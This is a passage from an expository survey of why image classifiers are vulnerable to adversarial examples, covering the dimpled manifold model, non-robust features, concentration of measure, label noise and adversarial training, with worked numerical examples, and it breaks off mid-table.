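Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how a boundary could end up so close to the data everywhere. In their model, the boundary moves towards the image manifold during the first few epochs, until the two nearly coincide. Over many further epochs, it develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The sloping boundary in the line example has this shape on a small scale, since it runs just below the nearby positive inputs and just above the negative ones.

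Shamir and colleagues argue that training tends to produce this shape because it is easy to reach. If the class scores change steeply in the direction off the manifold, a shallow dimple is enough to change the prediction for a training image. A boundary that ran between the classes, perpendicular to the manifold, would have to turn sharply wherever images of different classes are close together. On this view, adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images with their correct labels, mainly deepens the dimples. The boundary then turns more sharply around them, which could explain why adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unperturbed images.

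Plots of small networks trained on data from a line in a plane and from a plane in three-dimensional space show both phases. Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from test images to the decision boundary for a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The distance was already small before training, fell quickly in the first epochs, and then fluctuated without falling further.

They also approximated the manifold around each photograph with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. Attacks restricted to this manifold changed the image in meaningful ways, such as recolouring an aeroplane and shortening its wings when the target class was "bird". Attacks restricted to the remaining directions produced faint noise and needed much smaller changes, only slightly larger than those of an unrestricted attack.

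That difference in size is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because a boundary with no special relation to the manifold would produce the same pattern. Suppose a classifier's score were equally sensitive in all 3,072 directions and 26 of them lay on the manifold. A restricted attack can use only the part of the gradient in its own directions, so an on-manifold attack would need a perturbation √(3,072/26), or about 11, times as long as an unrestricted one, while an off-manifold attack would need one only 0.4% longer. Only a gap well above this baseline would support the model.

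Other results count against the model more directly. Xiao and colleagues found that an attack along the 500 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most did more damage than one along the 500 in which they vary least. If the scores were steepest off the manifold, the opposite would be more likely. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) object to manifold-based explanations in general because Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold. That finding shows that such explanations are incomplete but does not refute them, because a network can have both misplaced boundaries between realistic inputs and a boundary just off the manifold.

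### Fragile but real features

In the explanations so far, the directions off the manifold carry no information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the perturbations instead work by changing patterns that predict the class, although people never notice these patterns and tiny changes can reverse them. In the line example, this would mean that x2 is 0.02 for every positive input and −0.02 for every negative one. A classifier that uses only the sign of x2 would then always be right, but shifting x2 by just over 0.02 toward the opposite sign would make it wrong.

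Shamir and colleagues describe a two-class version of the main experiment behind this proposal, with cats and guacamole. Ilyas and colleagues trained one network on ordinary images and used it to perturb every cat image until the network classified it as guacamole, and every guacamole image until the network classified it as a cat. They then trained a new network on only the perturbed images, labeled with those wrong classes. Every label in this training set looks wrong to a person, yet the new network classified many unaltered test images correctly. This makes sense if the perturbations contain real guacamole features, which the new network learned and then detected in real pictures of guacamole.

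Shamir and colleagues explain this geometrically. The perturbations move the cats across the old network's boundary in one direction and the guacamoles across it in the other. The new network has to separate these shifted images, and it can do so with a boundary in almost the same place as the old one.

In the line example, take one input of each class, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and move each to the same distance on the other side of the sloping boundary. The positive input lands at (0.98, −0.20) with the label "negative", and the negative one at (−0.98, 0.20) with the label "positive". The old boundary fits these labels, but so does a vertical one with the classes reversed, which has a much larger margin. A linear classifier that starts from zero weights learns a negative weight on x1 and misclassifies both original inputs. For this explanation to hold, the new network would have to rely on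 x2 instead. That is enough to classify the originals if x2 carries a real signal. But if x2 is zero for every original input, it can't separate the classes, and the network has to arrive at the old boundary for some other reason.

The experiment therefore supports the explanation based on real features, but it does not show that all sensitivity comes from them. In the two circles and the reduced MNIST images, the unused directions contain no information about the class by construction, but networks were still sensitive in those directions. Repeating the relabelling experiment on such data would distinguish the two explanations. A new network should fail on unaltered inputs if it needs real features, and succeed if the geometry alone is enough.

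Testing whether a perturbation made for one network also fools others helps show whether the sensitivity comes from leftover initial weights or real features. Leftover initial weights differ at random between networks. In 3,046 unused dimensions, the leftover parts of two independent networks would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a perturbation based on one should have almost no effect on the other. Real features are in the data, so every network can learn them. Shamir and colleagues note that perturbations often transfer between networks with different structures and training sets, and call this the main open problem for their model. This transfer is good evidence that at least part of the sensitivity comes from something the networks share.

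### How many directions lead to a boundary

Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation of an image that changes the prediction, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found. If the boundary were flat, as in the line example, the search would end after one direction, because every direction perpendicular to the first would run parallel to the boundary. With ten classes and a flat boundary between the image's class and each of the others, it would end after at most nine directions.

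They found 50 such directions for each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, and stopped there only because they had set that limit. The boundary is therefore almost certainly curved, which the simple picture of a single tilted boundary leaves out.

They compared two networks with the same architecture, one with ordinary training and one trained against L2 perturbations of up to 0.5. Their accuracy figures imply the following numbers of images, out of 100, with a boundary within a given L2 distance:

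| Distance | Ordinary, closest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, closest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, the boundary was almost as near in the tenth direction as in the closest. Adversarial training flattened the boundary and moved it away in all these directions, with the greatest gain in those beyond the closest. After this training, 60 images still had a boundary at a distance of 1 in the closest direction, but only 19 did in the tenth. The training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 95.25% to 90.83%. For eight of the ten classes, the nearby regions belonged to a more even mix of other classes than before.

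These distances are upper bounds, like all distances found by attacks. Paiton and colleagues did not separate on-manifold from off-manifold directions. But if the manifold has 26 dimensions, at most 26 perpendicular directions can lie along it, so at least 48% of the change, measured by squared length and averaged over the 50 directions, must lead off the manifold. The ten directions in the table could still all lie along it.

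### How much of image space each class occupies

Salvatore and colleagues asked what a network's classes look like far from any photograph. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random static and follow the gradient until the probability is high enough. They then measure how evenly the samples vary in different directions with the participation ratio,

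(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is in one direction and 3,072 if it is equal in all the directions of CIFAR-10's space.

For an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 for each class, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Most of the samples looked like static. An ImageNet network had a ratio above 130,000, where the maximum possible was 150,528. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ones more accurate under attack had lower ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. In a few classes of the most robust networks, where the ratio was lowest, some samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

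Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks are sensitive because each class fills so much of the space that every image is close to it. They support this with a formula in which the distance from a random point to an ellipsoid shrinks as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. That is still an L2 distance of about 7, while a perturbation of 8/255 in every coordinate has an L2 length of only 1.7. The formula therefore doesn't explain why such small perturbations change the prediction.

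A high participation ratio does not imply sensitivity either. Tanay and Griffin describe two classes of images whose left half is static and whose right half is entirely black or entirely white. A linear classifier learns to use only the brightness of the right half. Its boundary is as far as possible from both classes, since every pixel on the right must change by 0.5 to reach it. Yet if the sampling procedure started from static, it would only have to brighten or darken the right half slightly, and the samples would still vary almost equally in all directions.

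The sampling method also produces part of the correlation. Random static starts with nearly the maximum participation ratio. The samples keep that high ratio if a network classifies slightly altered static as a cat, but the ratio can fall if large changes are needed. The ratio therefore partly measures how much static has to change before the network becomes confident, which is close to measuring robustness itself. Even so, the link between the ratio and robustness can be weak. One of the 18 networks classified 43.21% of test images correctly under attack, but its ratio for frogs was still 3,016.

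## How a small error rate can put errors close to most inputs

Small perturbations may also succeed because correctly classified inputs can be very close to realistic inputs that the classifier gets wrong. When inputs have many dimensions, this can happen even if errors are rare, whatever their cause.

The error set E contains every input that a classifier gets wrong. Its probability μ(E) is the chance that a new input from the source falls in E, which equals the test error on an unlimited test set. The mean distance d(E) is the average L2 distance from a random input to the nearest point of E. If both μ(E) and d(E) are small, the classifier is accurate, but most inputs have an error nearby.

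### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task where the manifold and every true label are known. Half the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions, and the network has to tell which sphere each input is on. A rule that checks whether the input's length is above or below 1.15 classifies every input correctly.

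The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, using each point once. It then classified 20 million new points without error, and they estimated its error rate at below 1 in 10 million. To find errors, they started from a random point, followed the gradient of the loss and rescaled the point to its original length after every step. This kept the search on the sphere, so the true class never changed. On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

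Nearly all of these errors must be flip errors, because at that error rate the final network would misclassify no more than about five of its 50 million training points. A new point on the inner sphere is typically about 1.2 from the nearest training point on that sphere, so the errors are much closer to a typical input than the training data are.

A simpler network shows how such rare errors can arise. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, the set of points where

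α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

and z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is always right if every α lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. With an unlimited supply of training points, it learned 500 coefficients in this range. With a million points, more than half of the coefficients fell outside it, but the estimated error rate was still at most 1 in 100 billion. A random point has similar squares in most coordinates, so coefficients that are too high and too low cancel. An attack moves the point towards the axes with the worst coefficients, where they no longer cancel.

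### Why no arrangement of errors keeps them far away

Gilmer and colleagues proved that the mean distance on the inner sphere can be no more than the order of

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where μ is the error rate there, n the number of dimensions and Φ again the cumulative normal distribution. The bound holds for any classifier. It rests on an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shape of a given size spreads least when it expands. On a sphere that shape is a cap, the part beyond a flat cut, so a cap is the error set with the greatest mean distance.

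The remaining step is to calculate where the cap starts. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, above or below zero. Nearly all of the sphere therefore lies close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that isn't very small. A cap that contains 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of 0.104. That is 6 degrees from the equator, compared with 78 degrees for a 1% cap on an ordinary globe. A cap that contains 1 in 10 million of the points starts at a height of about 0.23.

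Splitting the same total error into separate regions brings errors closer to most inputs, as with the slivers of tilted letters. The mean distance to an error is 0.104 for a single cap covering 1% of the sphere, about 0.08 for two caps of 0.5% at opposite poles, and about 0.05 for a hundred caps of 0.01% in perpendicular directions. Lowering the error rate increases this distance only slowly. To double it to 0.208, the single cap has to shrink from 1% of the sphere to about 1 in 600,000.

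Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with the distances measured for 60 trained networks, ranging from the ellipsoid network to one with eight layers and 29 million weights. All the distances were close to the greatest possible for the network's error rate. But the comparison includes only networks that made errors on a sample of a million random points. The very accurate network described above fits less well. A cap at a distance of 0.18 would contain about 1 in 35,000 points, hundreds of times that network's error rate, so its errors were closer than the error rate required.

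### Errors in random noise

Nobody knows the distribution of photographs well enough to repeat this calculation for them. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) instead used a known distribution, made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of one photograph. They assumed that the noise does not change the true class.

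Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance d from the photograph. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and this part has standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions. The network misclassifies a noisy copy when this part exceeds d. If μ is now the share of noisy copies that it gets wrong, then

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 therefore puts an error 0.23 from the photograph. The noise itself is much longer, with a length of about σ√n, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. In the larger image, the nearest error is therefore 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. More generally, *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) proves that for linear classifiers with random weights, the random noise needed to change a prediction is longer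 than the distance to the boundary by a factor of about √n.

Real boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on trained networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then ran a multi-step attack to find the nearest error. In several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departed from the line most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

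The formula's prediction can be far off for a single image. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, it predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, it predicted the label "miniature poodle" at 0.246, and the attack found it at 0.189. Another attack, which could target any class, found the label "indri" at only 0.024. The formula would fit that result only if the network classified 38% of the noisy copies as "indri".

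This link between noise and distance has been observed for unaltered photographs, but it is not a theorem. For example, a network could be right everywhere within 5.7 of a CIFAR-10 photograph and wrong everywhere beyond. It would misclassify about 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1, but the photograph would be 5.7 from the nearest error instead of 0.23. For the noisy copies, Ford and colleagues prove that at least half lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error set. The median distances they measured from noisy copies in five networks were close to this maximum.

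Training can make a network more robust to small changes without making it more accurate under noise. Adversarial training made one MNIST network robust to small L-infinity changes, apparently because the network learned to round each pixel to black or white. But its accuracy under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

### Photographs are not spread out evenly

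The sphere argument assumes that inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere, but photographs don't cover a sphere, or any other simple shape, uniformly. Several theorems relax this assumption. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises one group of them as showing that if a classifier divides a sphere, ball or cube into a few parts of reasonable size, most points are close to a part other than their own.

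Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for images whose numbers lie between 0 and 1, which form a cube. Their theorem allows any class distribution with a maximum density U, where U = 1 means that the class covers the cube evenly. It applies to any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, corrected a misprint in the bound. A random input of the class is misclassified, or lies within an L2 distance ε of an input with another predicted class, with probability at least

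1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

If U and ε are both 1, this is 99.3%, even though the CIFAR-10 cube has a diagonal of 55. Like the main theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, this one holds even for a perfect classifier. The formula is the same in L-infinity, but there a change of 1 can turn any image into any other, so the formula gives no useful guarantee at the usual radii.

Whether the bound is useful depends on U. If a class is spread evenly over a box half as wide as the cube in each of the 3,072 directions, U is 2^3072, and the bound stays below zero until ε reaches about 26, nearly the length of the box's diagonal. If the class lies exactly on a manifold of lower dimension, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little noise to every image gives the manifold some volume and so makes U finite, but U can still be far too large for the bound to be useful.

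Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how little of the cube real classes fill. They fitted the smallest box around each class, aligned with its principal directions, using photographs of seeds and food and pictures from ten image generators. For the seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about exp(−0.80n), or 10^−1067. At 96 by 96 pixels, the exponent was −2.91n. With an exponent of −0.80n, the bound is uninformative unless the mean squared change per number exceeds 0.80/π, or about 0.25, which means changing a typical number by half its full range. Successful attacks usually needed a mean squared change of less than 0.001.

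These volumes are probably too small, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues got enough points by making 100 altered copies of each seed photograph, and new photographs would vary in more ways. But the exponent would have to fall from 0.80 to about 0.0003 for the bound to matter at a mean squared change of 0.0001, so the evidence against applying this theorem to photographs is strong.

### The best and worst shapes for an error set

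On a uniform sphere, errors are close to most points even when they are placed as far from them as possible. If an error set of the same probability could lie far from most images in real data, the error rate alone could not explain why networks are sensitive.

Gilmer and colleagues found such a set for MNIST by taking the direction in which the digits vary most and counting the 1% of images farthest along it as errors. The mean distance from an image to this set is 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the mean distance to an error was only 1.3, and for an adversarially trained one with an error rate of 1.4%, it was an estimated 5.0. A similar cut across a direction with little variation gave a set with a mean distance of only 0.084, even though its probability was just 0.01%.

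Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general search for the error set that grows least when it expands by ε. In L-infinity they drew boxes around dense clusters of images and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. On CIFAR-10, one such set contained 5.94% of the test images and grew to 18.13% at a radius of 8/255. For a comparison with a network adversarially trained in 2018, they looked for a set with a similar error rate:

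| CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | Errors without perturbation | Errors including those within the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| Error set built by Mahloujifar and colleagues | 14.22% | 29.21% |

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, instead searched among error sets with a single flat boundary. This raised the estimated share of CIFAR-10 images on which an imperfect classifier can be safe from perturbations of up to 8/255 from about 82% to over 93%. They conclude that concentration of measure is not the main cause of adversarial examples in these datasets.

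That conclusion is sound in the sense that a CIFAR-10 error rate of about 5% does not force most images to be near an error. But nobody has trained a network that gets every image on one side of a cut wrong and every image on the other side right, and Mahloujifar and colleagues accept that doing so may be infeasible. Errors in real networks come from rare types, wrong labels and badly placed boundaries, so they may be scattered in many small patches instead of one large region.

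### Separated classes

CIFAR-10 images with different labels are several perturbation radii apart, so the geometry of the dataset doesn't rule out a perfect classifier, which would have no error set. The two spheres also allow one. They are 0.3 apart, so a rule that classifies points by whether their length is above or below 1.15 is correct everywhere within 0.15 of either sphere. Errors are therefore avoidable in principle, but the bound on d(E) applies to any network that still makes them.

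*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts most of its probability into a very small volume. The paper calls such a class "concentrated", a confusing term because concentration of measure implies almost the opposite. The classes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured appear to meet this condition, but it doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because the small regions of different classes could still be too close together.

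### What happens at higher resolution

Sensitivity could still grow with dimension for other reasons, even if high dimension does not make errors on photographs inevitable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions, using four architectures, each with ordinary training and with each of three defences. They measured the mean squared change per input value at which 90% of attacks succeeded. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for the most robust networks on food photographs and by a factor of more than 20 on generated pictures.

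Measuring the change per number makes the effect look larger than measuring it in L2. The larger images have 39 times as many numbers, so the L2 length of the perturbation for the food photographs rose from 2.0 to 5.2. But the length of the image grows about sixfold, so the perturbation still shrank relative to the image.

The extra dimensions don't make this decline inevitable. A network could first shrink a large image by averaging neighbouring pixels, then classify the small version. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attack on the large image would need at least as large a mean squared change as an attack on the small one. When Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images by copying each pixel into a square block, ordinary networks became easier to fool, although the limit for the best possible classifier stayed the same relative to image size. Networks therefore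 seem to use the additional detail in a fragile way. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the architecture.

### Unfitted points and flips in the same error set

On data like the 500-dimensional sphere, removing one source of error does little to reduce a classifier's sensitivity while the other remains, because the bound on d(E) depends only on the total error rate. Suppose a classifier on the sphere has a 5% error rate, with four percentage points from unfitted training examples and one from flips. If further training removes all the unfitted-point errors and adds no flips, the greatest possible mean distance rises by only 41%, from 0.074 to 0.104.

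Gilmer and colleagues note that the same inequality also limits how far most errors can be from correctly classified inputs. With a 1% error rate on this sphere, at least 97% of the misclassified points lie within 0.05 of a correctly classified one, whatever the shape of the error set. A stable region of unfitted points on this sphere, such as the shaggy ponies far from any boundary, would therefore have to be extremely rare. Photographs are not spread like points on a sphere, so the theorem does not rule out stable regions among them.

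The flat-boundary formula needs only the share of an image's noisy copies that a network gets wrong, so it stays the same when the mix of unfitted-point errors and flips varies. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images, so most of its errors were probably flips. An ImageNet network trained with noise of up to σ = 0.8 classified only 65.2% of training images and 54.0% of test images correctly at σ = 0.8, so many of its errors could come from unfitted training points.

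## Fitting wrong labels: curing one error source feeds the other

Suppose the CIFAR-10 training set contains a photograph of a horse with the label "deer". A standard network that trains for long enough will fit this label. Its class scores change continuously with the input, so it also predicts "deer" for every input very close to the photograph. If a test horse falls in this small region, the network misclassifies it. The mistake is a flip error because the network still classifies the correctly labelled horses around it as horses.

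Leaving the photograph unfitted would prevent the region from forming. But the training procedure cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on an unusual picture, so a method that skips wrong labels will probably also skip some pictures of unusual horses and then misclassify test images that resemble them. Reducing the training error to zero removes the errors caused by unfitted points but adds flips, and relaxing the fit does the opposite.

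### Small wrong regions close to every input

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, proved that the regions around wrong labels can come close to every input even as their total probability shrinks. They consider two classes and inputs that fill a bounded part of space. Both labels have some chance of occurring at every input, so any training example may carry the less likely one. The best possible classifier always gives the more likely label. Let A_n be the set of inputs where a classifier that interpolates n training examples disagrees with it. They assume that the probability that a new input falls in A_n goes to zero as n grows, so the total error approaches the lowest achievable. Even so, for any distance ε > 0, the probability that every input lies within 2ε of A_n approaches one as n grows.

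The proof covers the space with finitely many balls of radius ε. New training examples keep landing in each ball, and each has some chance of a wrong label, so eventually every ball contains a mislabeled example. The classifier fits the wrong label, so that example is in A_n, and it is within 2ε of every other input in the ball. In the limit the wrong regions are dense, meaning no part of the space is free of them.

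Belkin and colleagues also showed that such classifiers exist. One of their constructions takes a weighted vote among the nearest training points, with weights that grow without limit as the distance shrinks to zero. At a training point, its label outweighs the others, but a short distance away the majority label determines the prediction. Another construction divides the space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with training points at the corners, and interpolates linearly between the labels. If one corner of a triangle has a wrong label, the wrong region is a smaller copy of the triangle at that corner, with sides half as long and a quarter of the area. In ten dimensions, the corresponding region has 1/1,024 of the volume, although it still reaches halfway to the other corners.

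Because of the same geometry, a random input is far more likely to land near a wrong region than inside one. Suppose a ten-dimensional ball of radius R contains 500 mislabelled points, each with a wrong region of radius 0.1R. Each region fills 0.1¹⁰ of the ball, so a random input has about a 5 in 100 million chance of landing in one. An input within 0.3R of a region's edge is within 0.4R of its centre, and 500 × 0.4¹⁰ is about 5%. This is an upper limit, because the neighbourhoods overlap and partly extend outside the ball. If the mislabelled points are spread evenly, the figure is about 3%. A test set of a million inputs would then probably contain no errors of this kind, but about 30,000 would be within 0.3R of a wrong region.

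The example depends heavily on the dimension. In 26 dimensions, with the same 500 points and distances, at most 2 inputs in 100 million would be that close to a wrong region. The theorem avoids this problem only by letting the training set grow without limit.

### Robust error rises faster than test error

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves a version for a finite training set. It concerns the robust error, which also counts right answers that a small perturbation can make wrong. Suppose the inputs form 100 equally common clusters of radius ρ, each with a single class, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. With 92,000 training examples, a cluster contains about nine wrong labels on average. The chance that it contains none is about 1 in 10,000, so there is a 99% chance that every cluster has at least one. Two points in a cluster are at most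 2ρ apart, so every test input is then within 2ρ of a wrongly labelled training point. Any classifier that fits all the labels therefore has a robust error of 100% at radius 2ρ, even if its test error is close to zero.

To test the idea, they made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to either one MNIST image of a 0 or one of a 1, then flipped some of the labels. When the pixel noise was weak, the images of a class were almost identical and the network could not fit the wrong labels. Its training error stayed high, but its test error and robust error were both low. With stronger pixel noise, the network could tell individual images apart and fitted every label. Over a range of label noise rates, its test error then stayed near zero while its robust error rose steeply. Wrong labels were present in both cases, so they cause this sensitivity only if the network fits them.

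Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to varying shares of the training images in the full MNIST dataset. As the share grew, robust error again rose sharply, while test error rose much more slowly.

Stopping training early limits both the fitting of wrong labels and the sensitivity that comes with it. In the artificial task, the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones after 20 training steps. After 160 steps it had fitted both, and an attack found far more adversarial examples. In the network's last hidden layer, most of the later adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class. An attack that moves an image towards the nearest wrong label would produce this pattern.

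### Why a count of wrong labels is not enough

Real photographs may not form clusters that each contain one class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed that assumption. Choose any bounded region C, let μ(C) be its share of all inputs, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If a share η of the labels is wrong and the number of training examples is at least

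(8N / (μ(C)·η)) · log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier has a robust error of at least μ(C)/4 at radius ρ.

The difficulty is that N can be very large. For MNIST with an L-infinity radius of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem needs 10⁷⁸⁴ training images if C is the whole input space. Data on a low-dimensional manifold need far fewer balls, but they show that a gap between the theorem and experiments remains. In one set of CIFAR-10 results, a network trained with 10% label noise reached a robust error of 80% at a radius of 0.004, and one trained with 70% noise reached it at 0.001. If the distance to the nearest wrong label determined this radius, seven times as many wrong labels on a k-dimensional manifold would shrink it by a factor of 7^(1/k). The observed factor of four would require k to be about 1.4. With k = 26, the radius would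 shrink by only 7%.

A better proof can't solve this for classifiers in general. Paleka and Sanyal show that on a sphere in d dimensions, a classifier can fit 1.01^d training points, including those with wrong labels, and still have robust error close to zero. For 3,072 dimensions, that is about 19 trillion points. The points are so far apart that the classifier can keep each wrong region tiny and far from nearly all other inputs.

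Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, found a similar dependence on dimension when the target is a number instead of a class. If an attacker can move an input by r, about n·r^d training points are within reach, and the attacker can move the input to the noisiest one. Any model that passes through or near the noisy training values therefore has extra error, which grows in proportion to n·r^d while that number is small. Once n·r^d reaches about one, more data no longer reduces the error, and beyond that point more data can increase it.

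In one of their simulations, with 80 noisy observations of a curve, a smoothing method had a median loss of 0.072 and an interpolating method 0.093. When the inputs could shift by 0.05 on a range from −2 to 2, the losses rose to 0.158 for smoothing and 0.827 for interpolation. But the simulation had only one input dimension. In a 26-dimensional cube with 50,000 training points, n·r^d reaches one only when r is about two thirds of the cube's side.

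The large effect of label noise on real networks must therefore come partly from how they fit wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a line in a plane. A classifier can fit a wrong label with a T-shaped region whose stem touches the line at the mislabelled point and whose crossbar runs just above the line on both sides. Almost no test input falls in the stem, but every input beneath the crossbar is a small step away from a wrong answer. With regions of this shape, about 1/η training examples are enough to make a constant share of inputs sensitive. The T is invented, but it would explain how one wrong label can affect many distant inputs. It would also explain why adversarial examples lie off the manifold even though the mislabelled photograph is on it.

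### Wrong labels shrink the margins of correct ones

Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, measured how corrupted training examples affect the margins of the other training points. They corrupted 20% of the training images in MNIST and 10% in CIFAR-10. For some networks, they gave these images wrong labels. For others, they kept the labels but replaced the images with random static that had the same average and spread of pixel values as the originals. They trained networks of 11 sizes and searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary from 10,000 training images, counting only those to which the network gave their recorded labels.

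Wrong labels made the margins of the uncorrupted images considerably smaller. Static made them only slightly smaller, and on MNIST the difference disappeared in the largest networks. The MNIST comparison is uneven because the networks with wrong labels trained for 1,000 epochs and the others for 100. On CIFAR-10 all the networks trained for 500 epochs, and wrong labels still shrank the margins more than static did.

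Part of the explanation is that the distance between two points with different predictions limits their margins, as it does in a flip error. Changing one horse's label to "deer" gives every horse nearby a close neighbour of another class. Static is usually far from every photograph, so it imposes no such limit. In MNIST, wrong labels sharply reduced the distance from many images to the nearest image with a different label, and the uncorrupted images with the smallest margins tended to be close to mislabelled ones. In CIFAR-10, wrong labels greatly reduced that distance for relatively few images, but margins shrank anyway. Distance between photographs therefore explains less there, as it did in Paleka and Sanyal's calculation.

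### Human mistakes do less harm than random ones

Most of these experiments spread the wrong labels at random. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random mislabeling is nearly as harmful as letting an adversary choose which points to mislabel, if the random case is allowed a somewhat larger training set and perturbations twice as large.

Paleka and Sanyal compared human labelling mistakes with random ones, using versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which three people labelled each image and the majority decided. About 9% of the resulting labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. They trained some networks to fit these labels completely, and trained others on labels with the same amount of random noise. In both datasets, the human mistakes raised the robust error less than random ones did. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the human labels was almost as robust as one trained on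 the original labels.

They suggest that people mostly mislabel unusual images. The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images had higher memorisation scores than average, as unusual images tend to. Few other images lie close to a wrong region around a rare type of image. In a simple model where half the inputs belong to A common types and half to B rare ones, mistakes confined to the rare types can leave a robust error of only about A/B, while the same number of mistakes spread over all types makes a constant share of inputs sensitive. Human mistakes may also do less harm because people confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, which probably already have a boundary close by. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

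### Sensitivity without any wrong labels

Mistakes in the original CIFAR-10 labels are also unlikely to be the main reason ordinary networks are sensitive. Adding mistakes to 9% of the labels hardly changes a network's robustness, and the original mistakes are much rarer than that. Networks trained on the concentric spheres and the drawn curves have adversarial examples too, even though a formula or a program gives every label.

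Sanyal and colleagues agree that label noise is not the only cause, and also blame the features that networks learn. They trained one network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, then added up its scores within each of the 20 broader groups. This network had lower robust error at every radius than one trained directly on the 20 groups. Both sets of labels are equally correct, so the finer labels must have changed what the network learned.

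### What adversarial training leaves unfitted

Adversarial training requires a network to give the recorded label throughout a ball of radius ε around each example, not only at the example itself, which makes isolated examples harder to fit. Sanyal and colleagues illustrated this with two-dimensional data in circles of different sizes. An ordinary network classified every circle correctly, but with a very small margin around many of them. An adversarially trained network did not fit the smallest circles and left a larger margin around the others.

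They then gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary network fitted all the training labels. An adversarially trained network left 997 unfitted, and 994 of those were randomised. But if the random labels were drawn from all ten digits, about 8,100 of them were wrong, and the network still fitted roughly seven in eight of these.

On CIFAR-10 the selection has a cost. Sanyal and colleagues report the accuracy of one architecture on unaltered images after training with different L2 radii:

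| Training radius (L2) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
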